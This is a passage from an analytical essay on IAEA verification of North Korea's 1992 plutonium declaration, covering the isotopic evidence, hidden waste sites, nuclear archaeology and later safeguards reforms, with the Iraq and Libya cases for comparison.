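If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in the spring of 1990, every sample of it should have had a ratio of roughly 0.12 in July 1992. The IAEA instead found several ages, consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Albright, who explains the method, uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which makes a three-year-old sample seem about two months younger. That difference is too small to make three separation campaigns look like one.

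Cleaning was a more serious difficulty because it could, in principle, have made one campaign look like three. The operators had used solvents inside the glove boxes, and a solvent might remove one element more readily than the other. Suppose a swipe of two-year-old plutonium should have an americium-to-plutonium ratio of 0.10. If the solvent removed half of the americium and none of the plutonium, the ratio would fall to 0.05 and the plutonium would appear one year old. If it removed a third of the plutonium and none of the americium, the ratio would rise to 0.15 and the plutonium would appear nearly three years old.

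The inspectors had also taken swipes from nearby areas where the operators never used solvents, and these had the same type of inconsistency. That largely answers the objection, although Albright still says the dating results are not "incontrovertible".

Mixing is less of a problem for the IAEA's conclusion. A swipe with equal amounts of plutonium-241 from one-year-old and three-year-old residues would have a ratio of about 0.105 and appear two years old. Mixing can therefore hide campaigns, but it cannot make plutonium of a single age show a range of ages.

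Even so, the dates alone do not establish that North Korea had more plutonium than it declared. It could have divided the same few damaged rods among three campaigns. It could also have purified some of its plutonium a second time, which would have removed the americium and made the plutonium appear more recently separated. Either would have made the claim of a single campaign false without increasing the amount of plutonium. Fischer writes that the extra campaigns implied extra plutonium, but that inference depends on the isotopic evidence.

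### Plutonium and waste that did not match

The first plutonium to form in reactor fuel is plutonium-239. Some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. The longer and more intensely neutrons irradiate the fuel, the larger the share of the heavier isotopes.

Reprocessing does not change these shares, because all isotopes of plutonium behave almost identically in a chemical process. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, most of the plutonium goes into the product and a little escapes into the waste, and both portions should have the same isotopic mix. The IAEA found that the share of plutonium-240 in several waste samples and in the glove boxes differed from its share in the plutonium North Korea had presented. Albright adds that the plutonium in one waste tank did not match the plutonium in another.

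Blix explained the significance to members of the UN Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). He said the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that do not match, so there should be two more gloves somewhere. The waste must have come from separating other plutonium, which North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium must have left behind other waste, which inspectors had not seen.

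The mismatch in plutonium-240 was stronger evidence of undeclared material than the dating. Purifying the same plutonium again would change its apparent age but not its share of plutonium-240, so the mismatch had to come from fuel with a different history.

### The irradiation of the fuel

The IAEA also used the isotopic mix to calculate how much irradiation the fuel had received. This is measured as burn-up, the heat produced by each tonne of fuel, in megawatt-days. The IAEA calculated that the damaged rods had received more irradiation than North Korea had described.

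Higher burn-up means more plutonium in each rod. According to Albright, the plutonium in the IAEA's samples was slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239, with about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240. From American studies of similar reactors, he estimated that fuel containing plutonium of this composition had a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne and contained 0.27 to 0.30 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium.

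A rough comparison with the declaration is possible using the version that Lewis gives:

- Fuel in 86 rods of 6.2 kg each: about 533 kg
- Plutonium according to the declaration: 90 g, or about 0.17 g per kg of fuel
- Plutonium at 0.27 to 0.30 g per kg: about 144 to 160 g
- Difference: about 54 to 70 g

The result is only approximate because the two accounts disagree about the declaration. It suggests that a higher burn-up in the declared rods would have added tens of grams of plutonium. To obtain kilograms, North Korea would have had to reprocess far more rods than it declared.

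### How North Korea explained the results

Blix told the Security Council's members that many errors occur in initial declarations and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Inspectors had already resolved some minor discrepancies in North Korea's case. He also said that North Korea had cooperated much with the inspectors, and the two sides spent many hours on the larger problems.

North Korea attributed the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste to its 1975 experiment, saying that waste from the IRT fuel had mixed with the newer waste. That fuel came from a different reactor, so its plutonium could well have had a different isotopic mix, and a small amount of it in a tank might have altered a sample.

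The glove-box results are much harder to explain this way. North Korea had carried out the 1975 experiment at a separate laboratory, in hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material remotely). Construction of the Radiochemical Laboratory began only around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Someone might have pumped old waste into a new tank, but there was no obvious reason for it to reach cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium.

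The americium is also hard to reconcile with old contamination. By 1992, plutonium from 1975 would have had a ratio of about 1.3, more than ten times that of plutonium from 1990. A trace of it could make a sample from 1990 look as though it came from 1989, but it could never make a sample look younger, so it cannot explain plutonium that seemed to date from 1991.

On the burn-up, North Korea replied that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation. In any reactor of this type, fuel at the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. North Korean officials said that the arrangement of the control rods, which absorb neutrons, had also lowered irradiation on one side of the core during the first years. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials believed this could explain a few of the inconsistencies if one accepted North Korea's account of how the reactor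 had run. North Korea did not provide the operating records that would have supported that account.

Uneven irradiation might produce different isotopic mixes even within a single campaign, if the operators dissolved the rods in separate batches. But it doesn't affect the dating, which measures the americium that has built up since the plant separated the plutonium. North Korea needed separate explanations for the waste, the burn-up and the ages of the plutonium, and officials who were willing to accept its account of the reactor still had no good explanation for the glove boxes. Albright later wrote, in a passage Lewis quotes, that for many people the sheer number of anomalies was perhaps the strongest evidence.

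In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) call the findings definitive technical proof of deception. They are right that the analyses required samples from inside the plant, which no satellite could have replaced. However, a chemical mismatch can show that an account is wrong without showing that anyone meant to deceive, and the better evidence of intent came from outside the laboratory.

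### Two hidden waste sites

If North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, it had to put the additional waste somewhere. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared 90 grams would therefore have produced about 18 cubic metres, and one significant quantity about 1,600.

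In the autumn of 1992, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two places at Yongbyon that North Korea had not listed in its initial report. Analysts now call these places the Old Waste Site and Building 500.

The Old Waste Site was an outdoor concrete structure with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes for liquid and solid waste. The Soviet Union had helped other countries build similar stores beside IRT research reactors, and the IAEA knew the one at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, well. Later images of the Yongbyon site showed earth over the structure, no access road, and newly planted trees and shrubs. The waste store that North Korea had declared was across the road, and it was new and had hardly been used.

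The sources differ on when North Korea buried the site. A US official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both places shortly before inspections began, but Blix said the pictures of the covering work dated from the autumn of 1992. If Blix is right, North Korea covered the Old Waste Site after inspectors had started asking about the waste.

Building 500 is about 50 metres long and stands about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, behind a small ridge. Early images showed two storeys. Later ones showed earth piled around the lower storey, which made the building appear to have only one. The images also showed two trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested buried pipes. Albright dates the trenches to the winter of 1991–92, a few months before North Korea sent its initial report.

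Two IAEA officials had already been inside Building 500 when the agency saw this evidence of a lower storey. In May, North Korea had invited the agency to visit any site, declared or not. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the officials' brief visits under this offer, on 11 and 14 September, to two sites that the agency suspected were connected with nuclear waste. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work.

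According to Albright's fuller account, the North Koreans drove the officials on a Friday to a coal plant south of the building they had asked to see. When the officials objected, the North Koreans refused to take them to the right building, then changed their minds over the weekend. 11 September 1992 was a Friday, so the dates are consistent, and the coal plant was probably the site that the IAEA dismissed.

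On the Monday the officials had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint, and military officers escorted them through what looked like a one-storey warehouse for military equipment. They noticed that someone had recently pushed earth up against the walls. The floor slabs were also what they would expect in the two-storey building their information described. But they saw no way down to a lower floor and detected nothing nuclear, and the inspectors afterwards disagreed about whether the building was a waste site.

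It is unclear how much the inspectors knew before the visit. Albright writes in his 1994 article that the visit took place before the intelligence arrived, but in his later talk he says that the United States had told the IAEA where to go. Both could be partly true if the IAEA first received a location and saw the images of the lower storey later, which would also fit Blix's account. Either way, the visit shows that an inspector can learn little by walking through a building without instruments or access to the space below.

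When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea withdrew its invitation, and it later refused a formal request for a special inspection. It said that both sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and it objected to the agency's use of third-party information. The objection had some basis, because the information came from the intelligence services of a hostile state. The IAEA replied that its own analyses had first cast doubt on the initial report, and that it could not then ignore images of places where the missing waste might be. The agency had found the mismatch in July, before it received the images. It also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during a visit.

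Satellite images cannot show what a building contains, and no inspector has ever examined the waste at either site, but later evidence supports the IAEA's original reading of the Old Waste Site. North Korea began to dig it out in March 2023, after three decades in which people occasionally farmed the land above it. *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), published by 38 North, a website that follows North Korea, describes the structures that emerged as typical of a radioactive waste store. 38 North's analysts feared at first that North Korea might demolish the old vaults and destroy evidence of its past work. By 2025 they thought it had probably uncovered the vaults to use them again, and their *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes what looked like a second vault under construction about 100 metres away.

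### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA could not determine from these findings how much plutonium was missing. The laboratories had measured ratios between isotopes, and a speck from a ten-gram batch has the same ratios as a speck from a ten-kilogram batch. Knowing the number of campaigns did not help much either, because a campaign can be small.

Inspectors considered two explanations that fitted the results. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the IRT reactor than it had admitted. Albright estimates that the undeclared plutonium would then amount to a few tens of grams at most. Or North Korea might have taken many more rods out of the 5 MWe reactor and separated several kilograms of plutonium, possibly enough for a bomb. North Korea insisted that almost all of the 5 MWe reactor's original fuel was still inside it.

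A senior IAEA team told the North Koreans in January 1993 that it could not exclude either "grams or kilograms". To narrow the range, inspectors would have had to measure the volume of the undeclared waste and the concentration of plutonium in it. The most likely places to find that waste were the two sites North Korea would not let them sample.

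## Why could the missing plutonium never be measured?

Besides the waste, the IAEA could have examined the fuel inside the 5 MWe reactor to learn whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. North Korea said that nearly all of this fuel was the original load from 1986. If the operators had replaced much of it, the original rods, and the kilograms of plutonium in them, were unaccounted for. Between February 1993 and June 1994, the agency lost its chance to examine the waste or determine the fuel's history.

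### The demand for a special inspection

In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board saw satellite photographs of the sites and backed him. According to Albright, on 25 February the Board demanded access by 25 March. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) dates the Board's meeting two or three days earlier.

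On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, which a member may do with three months' notice if it believes its supreme national interests are threatened. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal days before it would have taken effect. The procedure was complete, but no inspector had got into either site. A state with something to hide may well prefer a finding of non-compliance to an inspection that shows how much it has hidden.

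For the next year North Korea mostly limited inspectors to maintaining their cameras and seals. Blix told the Board in December 1993 that such limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared facilities. When inspectors got a closer look at the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, they were surprised to find a nearly finished second processing line that would roughly double the plant's capacity.

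### The unloading of the reactor

In April 1994 North Korea shut down the 5 MWe reactor to change its fuel. The core held about 7,700 rods in 812 vertical channels, with up to ten rods stacked in each. The IAEA wanted to watch the unloading and to set aside a few hundred rods from particular positions for later measurement.

On 12 May North Korea told the agency that it had already started unloading the fuel. It let inspectors observe the rest of the work but would not let them choose any rods. It offered them samples from the cooling pond afterwards, but they declined because they would not know where in the core those rods had been. North Korea had said that the job would take two months, but its crews worked around the clock with a new unloading machine and removed nearly half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June Blix told the Security Council that the agency could no longer select the rods it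 needed. Most of the core was out by mid-June.

Position matters because irradiation is so uneven across the core that a rod's burn-up depends on where it sat as well as how long it was there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a central rod gains 80 megawatt-days per tonne each year and a rod halfway to the edge gains 50:

- Original rod halfway out, 1986 to 1994: 8 × 50 = 400
- Replacement rod at the centre, 1989 to 1994: 5 × 80 = 400
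- Original rod at the centre, 1986 to 1994: 8 × 80 = 640

A laboratory that measures 400 in a rod from an unknown position cannot tell whether the rod is original. If the rod is known to be from the centre, 400 suggests that it is a replacement. Inspectors would also have needed some idea of how hard the reactor had run, but measuring several hundred rods from known positions would have shown the pattern across the whole core.

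North Korea's refusal is more suspicious than its haste. If its account was true, labelling a few hundred rods would have been an easy way to support it. It may also have valued the uncertainty, since it was negotiating with the United States at the time.

On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance, and suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, but the agency considered it still bound by its safeguards obligations. The rods stayed in the pond and still had some value as evidence. May and colleagues thought that neutron measurements could give the rods' plutonium content, but would be a poor guide to the reactor's history without more information, such as the operators' log books.

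### Estimates from outside

Analysts without access to the fuel could still estimate how much plutonium the reactor was capable of making. A reactor of this type produces about 0.9 grams of weapon-grade plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, a figure that can vary by up to 10 per cent. Albright's formula multiplies this by the reactor's yearly heat output. The capacity factor is that output as a share of what the reactor would produce at full power all year:

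- Plutonium per year in kg = thermal power in MW × capacity factor × 365 × 0.0009
- At 25 MW and a capacity factor of 80 per cent: 25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.0009 ≈ 6.6 kg

Eight years at this rate would have produced 53 kg of plutonium. Few people believed that figure, because the reactor had run badly at first and US intelligence did not know its exact power in those years.

A better estimate starts from a reactor shutdown in 1989, the most likely time for North Korea to have removed fuel secretly. The US defense secretary, Les Aspin, said in December 1993 that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, but another US official later put it closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and calculated that, with one unloading machine, North Korea would have needed about 65 days to empty the core and 100 to 130 days to empty and refill it. In 70 days, it could therefore have replaced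 about half to two-thirds of the fuel with one machine, or possibly all of it with two.

He took the range as 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel and used the plutonium content that he had derived from the IAEA's samples, about 0.285 kg per tonne:

- 25 tonnes × 0.285 ≈ 7 kg
- 50 tonnes × 0.285 ≈ 14 kg

After a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing, North Korea would have had about 6 to 13 kg, enough for one bomb and perhaps two. To reach the top of this range, the reactor would have had to run at the equivalent of full power for about 55 per cent of its first three years, which is hard to reconcile with its early troubles. May and colleagues also allowed for up to 50 tonnes of fuel but estimated at most 8.5 kg of plutonium, which implies a lower burn-up.

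These calculations show how much plutonium North Korea could have removed in 1989, but there is no direct evidence that it removed anything beyond the damaged rods, so Albright set his lower limit at the roughly 100 grams that North Korea had declared. The IRT research reactor is another source of uncertainty. May and colleagues estimated that North Korea could have made up to about 4 kg there by irradiating pieces of natural uranium, far more than the tens of grams Albright had suggested could have come from undeclared reprocessing of IRT fuel.

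### The Agreed Framework put the question off

The United States responded to the unloading by seeking UN sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994 and restarted negotiations, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel factory and to stop building the two larger reactors. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for it to receive light-water reactors totalling about 2,000 megawatts, a type less suited to making bomb material.

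North Korea could put off settling the question of its past production. It had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only once a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete, but before it received the key nuclear components. Until then, Carlson explains, the IAEA could not inspect sites away from Yongbyon, except for one unfinished reactor.

This bargain was defensible. Albright estimated that the fuel in the pond contained about 25 kg of plutonium, and the larger reactor at Yongbyon might have made 40 to 53 kg a year. The United States could stop North Korea from using either if it was willing to wait to find out about the missing plutonium, which was at most 13 or 14 kg. But evidence deteriorates over time, and the delay gave North Korea a reason to withhold cooperation until the promised reactors were nearly ready.

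The IAEA said in September 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 initial report. As of 2002, the key components were due in mid-2005, so the work had to begin by mid-2002. The IAEA and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, and North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work.

Full cooperation might not have produced an exact answer either. May and colleagues imagined a case in which the waste sites indicated 8 kg of separated plutonium, while North Korea amended its declaration to 6 kg and presented that amount. They wrote that inspectors might never resolve the difference, even with open facilities and interviews with workers. They suggested that inspectors could realistically aim to account for the plutonium to within about 25 per cent of the amount the waste implied, or 2 kg in this case. The IAEA might accept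 such a gap from a state that had cooperated fully, but it would be unlikely to accept a gap of more than a few kilograms from one that still seemed to be hiding something.

The Agreed Framework broke down before anyone could try this. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea then denied. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in December and ordered the inspectors out. It restarted the reactor in early 2003 and said that by June it had reprocessed all the rods from the pond. If that is true, the rods whose positions the IAEA had failed to record no longer exist.

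### The 2008 declaration

North Korea made a second declaration during the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In 2007 it promised a "complete and correct" account of all its nuclear programmes. According to the US Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, it gave a US official about 19,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986, on 8 May 2008. On 26 June it submitted a declaration of some 60 pages to China, which chaired the relevant working group.

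The declaration is not public, and press reports of its contents conflict. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, cites one report that North Korea declared 37 kg of plutonium and another that it declared 30.8 kg, including 2 kg used in its first nuclear test in 2006. US estimates for the period before that test went as high as 50 kg.

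The declared figure of 37 kg is plausible. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) uses a computer model of the reactor to estimate that it made about 27.6 kg by 1994 and 12.8 kg between 2003 and 2005. After a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing, that leaves about 36 kg. But the calculation assumes that no fuel left the core in 1989, so its agreement with the declaration cannot show whether any did.

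The declaration also covered less than North Korea had promised. It left out warheads, and North Korea dealt with enrichment in a separate confidential message that only acknowledged American concerns. According to press reports, US personnel then found traces of highly enriched uranium on the operating records. The traces did not prove that North Korea had an enrichment plant, but they gave the Americans another reason to want samples from its facilities.

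The United States proposed a verification plan that July, and North Korea objected to sampling and to inspections at undeclared sites, the measures that had caused it trouble in 1992. It also argued that verification belonged in the last phase of denuclearisation, and that the United States had promised to remove it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for the declaration alone. North Korea stopped disabling its facilities in August and had the IAEA's seals removed from the reprocessing plant in September.

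In October 2008 the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, returned from Pyongyang, and American officials said North Korea had agreed to let inspectors take samples out of the country and visit undeclared sites by mutual consent. The United States removed North Korea from its terrorism list, but part of the agreement was apparently only verbal, and North Korea denied having accepted sampling. In December the six governments failed to agree on a written version. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again.

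The operating records were an improvement on what was available in 1992. They would have allowed the kind of cross-checking the IAEA did in South Africa, but nobody could compare them with the plant without samples.

### What the reactor's graphite could show

Nuclear archaeology is a way to estimate past production even without the old fuel rods. The 5 MWe reactor's core is built of graphite blocks, which slow down neutrons and stay in place when the operators change the fuel. The graphite contains traces of boron, about a fifth of it boron-10 and the rest boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly changes. Their ratio therefore shows how many neutrons have passed through the graphite, and those neutrons also made the plutonium in the nearby fuel.

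In the procedure Kang describes, inspectors drill small samples, about 1 cm across and 2 cm long, from many places in the core and measure the boron ratio in each. A computer model converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium made nearby. The inspectors then fit a three-dimensional map to these results and add up the total. Using simulated samples from 200 locations in a quarter of the core, Kang estimated 42.84 kg for a reactor that had made 42.39 kg in the simulation, an error of 1.1 per cent. Because a model supplied the samples, this tests the arithmetic more than the method. But the method has worked on real graphite at the American plutonium reactors at Hanford and at a British power reactor.

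De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the reactor had made 77 kg of plutonium in total by 2020. By their calculation, this would have raised the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 in its graphite from about 4, the value in fresh graphite, to about 45. A 1 per cent error in measuring the ratio would change the estimated total by only 0.6 kg. The real error would be larger, because that figure leaves out uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation.

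Such a measurement gives the total since 1986. It does not show when the reactor made the plutonium or when the operators took fuel out. It also cannot show where the plutonium went, which de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt had to estimate:

- Made by 2020: 77 kg
- Lost in reprocessing and in making metal: 14.6 kg
- Used in four nuclear tests: 22 kg
- Remaining: 40.4 kg

North Korea could greatly misstate how much plutonium was lost or used in tests. The estimate assumes that the 2006 test used 6 kg of plutonium, while North Korea reportedly said 2 kg. The 4 kg difference is half a significant quantity, and measuring the graphite could not show which figure is right. Measurements of this reactor's graphite also would not detect any plutonium from the IRT.

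Inspectors would need access to the reactor before anyone dismantled it, and the original graphite would still have to be there. Some ways of disabling a reactor would damage the record in the graphite. May and colleagues suggested making the graphite permanently unusable by treating it with a spray or resin containing boron. Doing that before inspectors took samples would contaminate the boron they wanted to measure.

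### What the waste could show

Reprocessing waste may preserve information that the graphite does not, including how many loads of fuel went through the plant. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) tested this in a computer simulation in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*. Bayesian inference starts with a range of values that the investigator considers possible, called the prior, and gives more weight to the values that best explain the measurements. In this test, the measurements were eight simulated isotope ratios, each with an uncertainty of 5 per cent, from a tank of mixed waste.

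In one version of history, the first core stayed in the reactor until 1994 and the tank held waste from five cores. In the other, North Korea also unloaded a full core in 1989, so there were six. For the five-core history, Jung and colleagues tried three sets of priors for how heavily each core had been irradiated and how long ago it came out of the reactor:

- With realistic priors, based on what outsiders already know, the analysis added little. It narrowed the burn-up of the 1986–1994 core and barely changed most of the other estimates.
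- With much wider priors, it found the correct burn-up of all five cores, which shows that the waste does contain the information.
- With wrong priors, set too high to include the true burn-up, the results piled up at the bottom of the permitted range. Inspectors who had taken those ranges from a state's declaration would know that something was wrong and that the true values were lower.

Jung and colleagues could not determine when each core had left the reactor under any of the three, but they had more success determining the number of cores. When they compared a five-core model with a six-core model, the comparison favored the one that matched the simulated history both times. The IAEA could not answer a similar question in 1994.

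The analysis changed the estimate of total plutonium only modestly, from 81 ± 3 kg to 79 ± 2 kg if the first core had stayed in place, or to 83 ± 3 kg if North Korea had unloaded it in 1989. These ranges overlap, so the core count would be more useful evidence than the total.

Jung and colleagues present this as a simulation that still needs testing on real waste from reactors with known histories. They also left out the possibility that North Korea removed only part of the core in 1989, although Albright's lower figure of 25 tonnes assumes it did. The simulation also puts all the waste in one tank, which is a more serious problem for checking completeness. If North Korea had kept the 1989 waste in a separate, undeclared tank, samples from the declared one would still fit the five-core history. Inspectors would still need to find every tank, including any at the two sites they could not sample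 in 1993.

### What the IAEA can see in 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 and relies heavily on satellite images. In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea told the agency's Board that the 5 MWe reactor was still operating (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in April that activity at the reactor was increasing rapidly and operations at the reprocessing plant had also risen. He put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

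Satellite images can show that a plant is running but reveal much less about what it produces. In a 28 August report, the IAEA identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as a uranium enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). According to ExchangeMonitor (2026), the agency compared satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June, which showed centrifuges on both floors. The agency could see inside the building only because North Korea had published those photographs.

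Enriched uranium from such a plant leaves no trace in the reactor's graphite or its waste, so neither method would detect it. The reactor also keeps adding to the plutonium inspectors would have to account for. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that each of its four operating periods between 2003 and 2018 produced about 12 or 13 kg, give or take 2 kg. The combined uncertainty from those four periods alone is about 8 kg, comparable to the 6 to 13 kg that North Korea may have separated from fuel removed in 1989.

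## Were later declarations more complete, once inspectors had stronger powers?

Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the dispute with North Korea persuaded the IAEA's member states that inspectors could not check whether a declaration was complete with their usual powers. Perricos told PNNL that the agency changed in stages, as each case brought new techniques.

### What the IAEA gained

Some of the changes needed no new agreement. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could request special inspections and obtain additional information for them, and member states began to supply satellite images and other intelligence. The Board also asked for earlier notice of new plants, and the IAEA now wants design information as soon as a state decides to build one. Previously, a state usually had to send the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material first entered the plant,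 so it could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

Environmental sampling, which had exposed inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration, became a regular part of inspections in the mid-1990s. If an operator has declared only uranium enriched to 4 per cent and a swipe sample contains particles enriched to 60 per cent, the operator has to explain them.

Other measures went beyond the existing agreements, so states had to consent to them separately. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol for this purpose. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states now have one in force.

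A state with an additional protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its nuclear plans for the next ten years and its fuel-cycle research, including research that uses no nuclear material. It also declares any factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, and reports its exports of such equipment every three months.

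The export reports let the IAEA check one state's declaration against another's. Suppose a supplier reports exporting 1,200 centrifuge rotors, while the buyer declares a plant with 1,000 centrifuges and 50 spare rotors. Inspectors can then ask about the other 150, even if they have no idea where a second plant might be. This method doesn't work for smuggled rotors, because smugglers don't file export reports.

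The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Away from declared sites, they can ask to take environmental samples at any location they choose. A state that cannot provide access there must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location. States may also shield commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything in the wider declarations and needs a reason to check, such as an inconsistency.

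A determined state can still refuse, as North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993. But requests under the protocol are routine, so making one that the state might refuse is less dramatic. Kelley describes the "transparency visit" as another way around the problem. It is an informal visit that both sides can call voluntary, and it lets them settle a question privately even when the IAEA can show that the state broke its agreement.

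South Korea provides some evidence that the wider declarations work. In August 2004, six months after its protocol took effect, it told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The amount was trivial, but South Korea reported the omission itself when it had to account for its research.

### The broader conclusion

For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA reports each year that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an additional protocol, the agency can draw the broader conclusion, which covers undeclared material as well. South Africa first received this conclusion for 2010. The agency has drawn it for a little over half of the states with both agreements, and the first evaluation can take years.

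Before the agency draws the conclusion, analysts compare the state's declarations with everything else the agency knows about the state, including inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. They follow up any inconsistencies. The agency can draw the conclusion if no sign of undeclared material or activities is left unexplained.

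How much a lack of signs is worth depends on how likely the analysts were to see one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is hiding something, and that an honest state never leaves an unexplained sign. These figures are invented, and the IAEA does not publish a probability of this kind:

- If the evaluation would detect 70 per cent of hidden programmes, the chance after a clean result is (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3 per cent.
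- If it would detect only 20 per cent, the chance is (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8 per cent.

In the second case the evaluation has hardly changed anything, although the agency would have found "no indication" both times.

Iraq and Syria show what strong access rights can achieve, because inspectors there had rights that were stronger on paper than anything in the protocol. But neither these cases nor Libya's is a direct test of the protocol. Iraq made most of its declarations before the protocol existed, Libya accepted one only after confessing, and Syria's declaration concerned chemical weapons.

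### Iraq: several final declarations

Iraq had been under a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare within 15 days all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and inspectors could now go anywhere.

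Iraq's declarations that month mentioned no enrichment programme. In June, guided by US intelligence, inspectors went to two military sites to look for equipment that Iraq was moving. Soldiers kept them out of the first. At the second, near Fallujah, the inspectors photographed trucks driving off with huge magnets while soldiers fired warning shots. The magnets belonged to electromagnetic separators, which bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter U-235 follows a tighter curve. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few expected Iraq to revive it.

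On 7 July Iraq admitted working on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, but said it was all peaceful. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to give the papers back.

The Security Council had by then demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure, and Iraq produced several over the following years. The most important revision came after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq hurriedly led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. It also admitted to a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from the HEU in its research reactor fuel. That HEU was under safeguards, so Iraq had declared it correctly and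 completely while planning to seize it.

Iraq submitted a new nuclear declaration in September 1996. In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the programme and no indication that Iraq could still produce a useful amount of bomb material. The IAEA reached this point six and a half years after Iraq's first declaration, with a large team and almost unlimited rights of access.

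### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, often without keeping proper records. When it later disclosed this, inspectors dug up fragments and tried to count them. They could account for most of the missiles, but liquids were much harder. For example, Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it, but could not prove either claim.

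Because Iraq had lied repeatedly, many governments took the gaps in its account as evidence that it was still hiding weapons. But Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspections by 2003, told the Security Council that nobody should jump to the conclusion that unaccounted-for weapons existed, although he could not rule it out.

According to Kelley, Iraq reversed course in 2003 and cooperated extensively to try to delay an invasion. The IAEA thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme was left, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Troops found thousands of chemical shells and rockets over the years, mostly in poor condition, but these were left over from before 1991.

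Iraq's declarations had been false for years, but by 2003 its central claim that it had no banned weapons was largely true. Inspectors could not confirm this, partly because Iraq had destroyed the evidence that would have supported it.

### Libya: a disclosure with a supplier to check it against

Libya had been under a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1980. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it was giving up a nuclear weapons programme. It had failed to report imports of uranium, including uranium hexafluoride, and experiments in processing it. It had also bought centrifuges and ordered parts for thousands more from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

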